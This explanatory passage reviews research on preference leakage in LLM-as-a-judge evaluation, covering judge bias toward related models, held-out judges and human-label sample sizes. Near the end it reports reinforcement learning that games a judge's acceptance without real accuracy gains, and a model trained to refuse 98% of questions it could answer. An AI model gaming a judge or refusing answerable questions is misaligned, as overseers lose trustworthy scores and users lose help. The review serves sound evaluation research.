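Preference leakage is the inflation of a model's score when the judge is related to the model that supplied the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies three kinds of relatedness. The supplier and the judge can be the same model, one can inherit from the other (by being fine-tuned from it or trained on its output), or they can belong to the same family.

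GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B were then fine-tuned separately on each set of answers, which gave each supplier model two "students". The students started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included other models' text. The three suppliers then judged the students against one another on the 500 difficult questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0.

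On AlpacaEval, a Mistral model trained on data from GPT-4o beat one trained on data from Gemini 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 36.8% of the time when Gemini was. The average of these win rates is 45.95%, and the rate with GPT-4o as the judge is 19.9% above it. The same calculation for the Gemini-trained model gives 16.9%, and the mean of the two results, 18.4%, is the preference leakage score. When the two models are about equally good, the score is close to the number of percentage points the win rate shifts when the judge changes. It doesn't show how much each judge contributes to that shift.

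The table gives the scores averaged over both benchmarks, including later tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Suppliers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
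| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Every pair with Gemini had substantial leakage, while two of the other pairs had almost none. Li and colleagues suggest that students have more to pick up from a supplier with a more distinctive style.

In further tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 19.3% to 22.3% when the judge and the supplier had an inheritance relationship, nearly as high as when the supplier itself was the judge. The score fell to 8.9% with close relatives as judges (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and to 2.8% with older ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). Li and colleagues also mixed the supplier's answers with human-written text or other models' answers, varying the supplier's share of the data from 10% to 70%. Leakage rose with that share, and they found no threshold below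 which it disappeared.

The judges could not reliably tell whether an answer came from their own student. GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time, Llama 41.8% and Gemini 53.2%. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain identifiable traces. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on subjective questions.

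Telling the judge in its prompt to be impartial doesn't stop it from favouring its student. On pairs that people had labelled, GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer more often than it wrongly chose the other answer, by 17.8 percentage points. With an instruction to be impartial, the gap was 18.3 points. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a separate set of labelled examples cut the gap to 7.3 points, but a developer who has such labels can also use them to measure the trained model directly.

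### When the judge only selected the data

In most of those experiments, the judge or its relative wrote the training text, which a filtering judge doesn't do. In the closest comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between two answers, and Li and colleagues used the choices for DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, against 23.6% for fine-tuning on answers those models wrote. Li and colleagues credit DPO for the drop, but they changed both the training method and the judge's role, so either could explain it. A shift of about 5 points is still more than twice the real gain in the invented case.

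Later work on selection has mostly measured whether a judge's traits reach the trained model, not whether the judge then overrates that model. Magistrali and colleagues' animal-loving judge, described earlier, is one example. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used only a judge's scores. Two small models wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge given a favourite animal scored the lists. The preference reached the trained model in 17 of 48 set-ups, but the shifts were small, roughly a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of the other model family, because those judges' preferences favoured different strings.

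Research on search engines offers a closer parallel, since a ranking model chooses and orders text without writing it. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) compares an ideal ordering of passages, built from human relevance labels, with one by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The ideal ordering scored 0.892 and Gemini's 0.747 when graded with the human labels, but 0.864 and 0.947 when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge. The ideal ordering had the same advantage in the first comparison, because the same labels were used to build and grade it. Selecting text can therefore be enough to get a higher score from a grader with similar standards, even if the selecting model wrote none of it.

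A judge's approval partly reflects real improvement. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reports that reordering one system's results by a language model's relevance grades raised the system from seventh to third place under automatic grading and from ninth to fourth under human grading.

DeShong and colleagues tested for leakage in two dental hygiene coaches trained on text written by Claude Sonnet 5. They checked whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the coaches more generously, relative to GPT-6.1 Sol, as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,800 examples. This did not happen for both coaches on any of the seven measures. But the test could easily have missed an effect, because Claude had written all the examples in even the smallest training set, and each comparison used only 200 responses per model.

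### Small judges inherit their teacher's preferences

A small judge trained to serve as an independent grader can pick up the preferences of the model that taught it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations. In comparisons between GPT-4 and other models, people preferred GPT-4's answer 62.8% of the time, while the small judge preferred it 75.3% of the time. On a second test, in which GPT-4 had written deliberately flawed answers, the small judge picked the better answer only 18.2% of the time, down from 32.2% before fine-tuning.

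Their correction, AGDe-Judge, adds an "assistant" model that doesn't share the teacher's bias, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo or a small Qwen model:

1. They train a scoring model on the pairs where teacher and assistant agree, and use it to drop pairs without a clear difference in quality.
2. The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's explanations to take account of them.
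3. They fine-tune the small judge on the corrected data.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the assistant, the small judge chose GPT-4's answers 68.7% of the time, about halfway back to the human rate. Its accuracy on the flawed answers rose to 39.1%, still below the 50% expected by chance. The judge also became slightly more accurate on ordinary comparisons. Liu and colleagues tested only GPT-4 as the teacher.

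In a self-revision pipeline, a small judge's bias toward its teacher's answers matters less directly, because the teacher wrote neither of the answers being compared. But the small judge may still favor features typical of its teacher's writing, such as vividness and detail, over relevance. If a large judge taught the small one that filtered the revisions, neither can grade the trained model independently. The large judge could catch mistakes that only the small one makes, but not those they share.

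### Choosing a held-out judge

A held-out judge is one that the developer uses only for grading, not in training. It should be unrelated to both the filtering judge and the generator. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare only other models' answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges, even though no judge had supplied training data.

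Grading with a separate judge costs little in computing. Comparing the old and new models on 1,000 prompts in both orders takes 2,000 calls, or $64 with GPT-6.2 Astra at the earlier example's prices. The bigger drawback is that a capable judge reserved for grading can't be used for filtering, and the developer may have few others to choose from. A provider's ban on developing competing models may also cover grading that guides further training. The developer also can't use the held-out judge for smaller decisions, such as picking the best of ten trained versions, because selecting versions by its ratings makes it a filter too.

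Published checks with held-out judges have sometimes confirmed the original gain. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) describes models trained with GPT-5.4 as the judge and then graded by Claude and Gemini models. The scores changed, but the three methods compared kept the same quality ranking for the Qwen-based models. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), which improved an agent's prompt rather than its weights, the gain was 0.069 with the original judges and 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8. That comparison covered only 12 tasks, but it shows that the gain isn't always larger with the original judge.

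A held-out judge can still share the filtering judge's preferences, as most of the judges in Soumik's test did for markdown. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with people.

### How many human labels a check needs

The developer can have people compare the old and new models' answers without knowing which is which or what any judge decided. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of comparisons is

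> comparisons needed = 2 / (win rate − 0.5)²

with the win rate written as a fraction. The costs below use the earlier estimate of $2.50 to $3.75 per label, though a careful comparison of two long answers may cost more.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Cost with one label each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | $500–$750 |
| 55% | 800 | $2,000–$3,000 |
| 52% | 5,000 | $12,500–$18,750 |

If the filtering judge's 61% win rate in the hypothetical example were accurate, about 165 comparisons would be enough to distinguish it from 50%. Detecting the real win rate of 52% takes 5,000 comparisons and costs two to three times as much as the $6,400 filtering job. A sample of 100, the number of questions Li and colleagues gave their human annotators, can reliably detect only win rates of about 64% or more.

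Allowing people to call a tie makes the check cheaper. In the hypothetical case, 600 of the 1,000 comparisons are ties, and the trained model wins 220 of the remaining 400, or 55%. The developer then needs 800 comparisons that aren't ties, which takes about 2,000 prompts and costs $5,000 to $7,500.

Disagreement between annotators raises the cost further. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators gave the same label to only 266 of 400 pairs. At that rate, a developer who wants 800 pairs on which two people agree would need about 1,200 pairs and 2,400 labels, which would cost $6,000 to $9,000. A developer with less money can still use a small sample to rule out a large gain. If 200 human verdicts put the win rate at 50%, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the filtering judge's figure of 61% is very unlikely to be right.

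### Tasks with checkable answers

When a program grades a task, the generator can't score well just by matching a judge's preferences, so these tasks can show whether a gain exists only in the judge's verdicts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can raise a judge's acceptance rate while true accuracy stays flat. Such tests are easy to run, but they can't measure whether advice has become clearer or kinder, which may be what the revisions were for.

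Even with an answer key, an overall score can hide damage that the judge caused. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or admit they didn't know. One judge wrongly rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained with it then refused 98% of new questions of that kind, although it answered 94% of them correctly when the researchers blocked "I don't know". The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate didn't reveal the loss, so a developer needs to compare results by topic, especially on topics where the filter rejected unusually many revisions.
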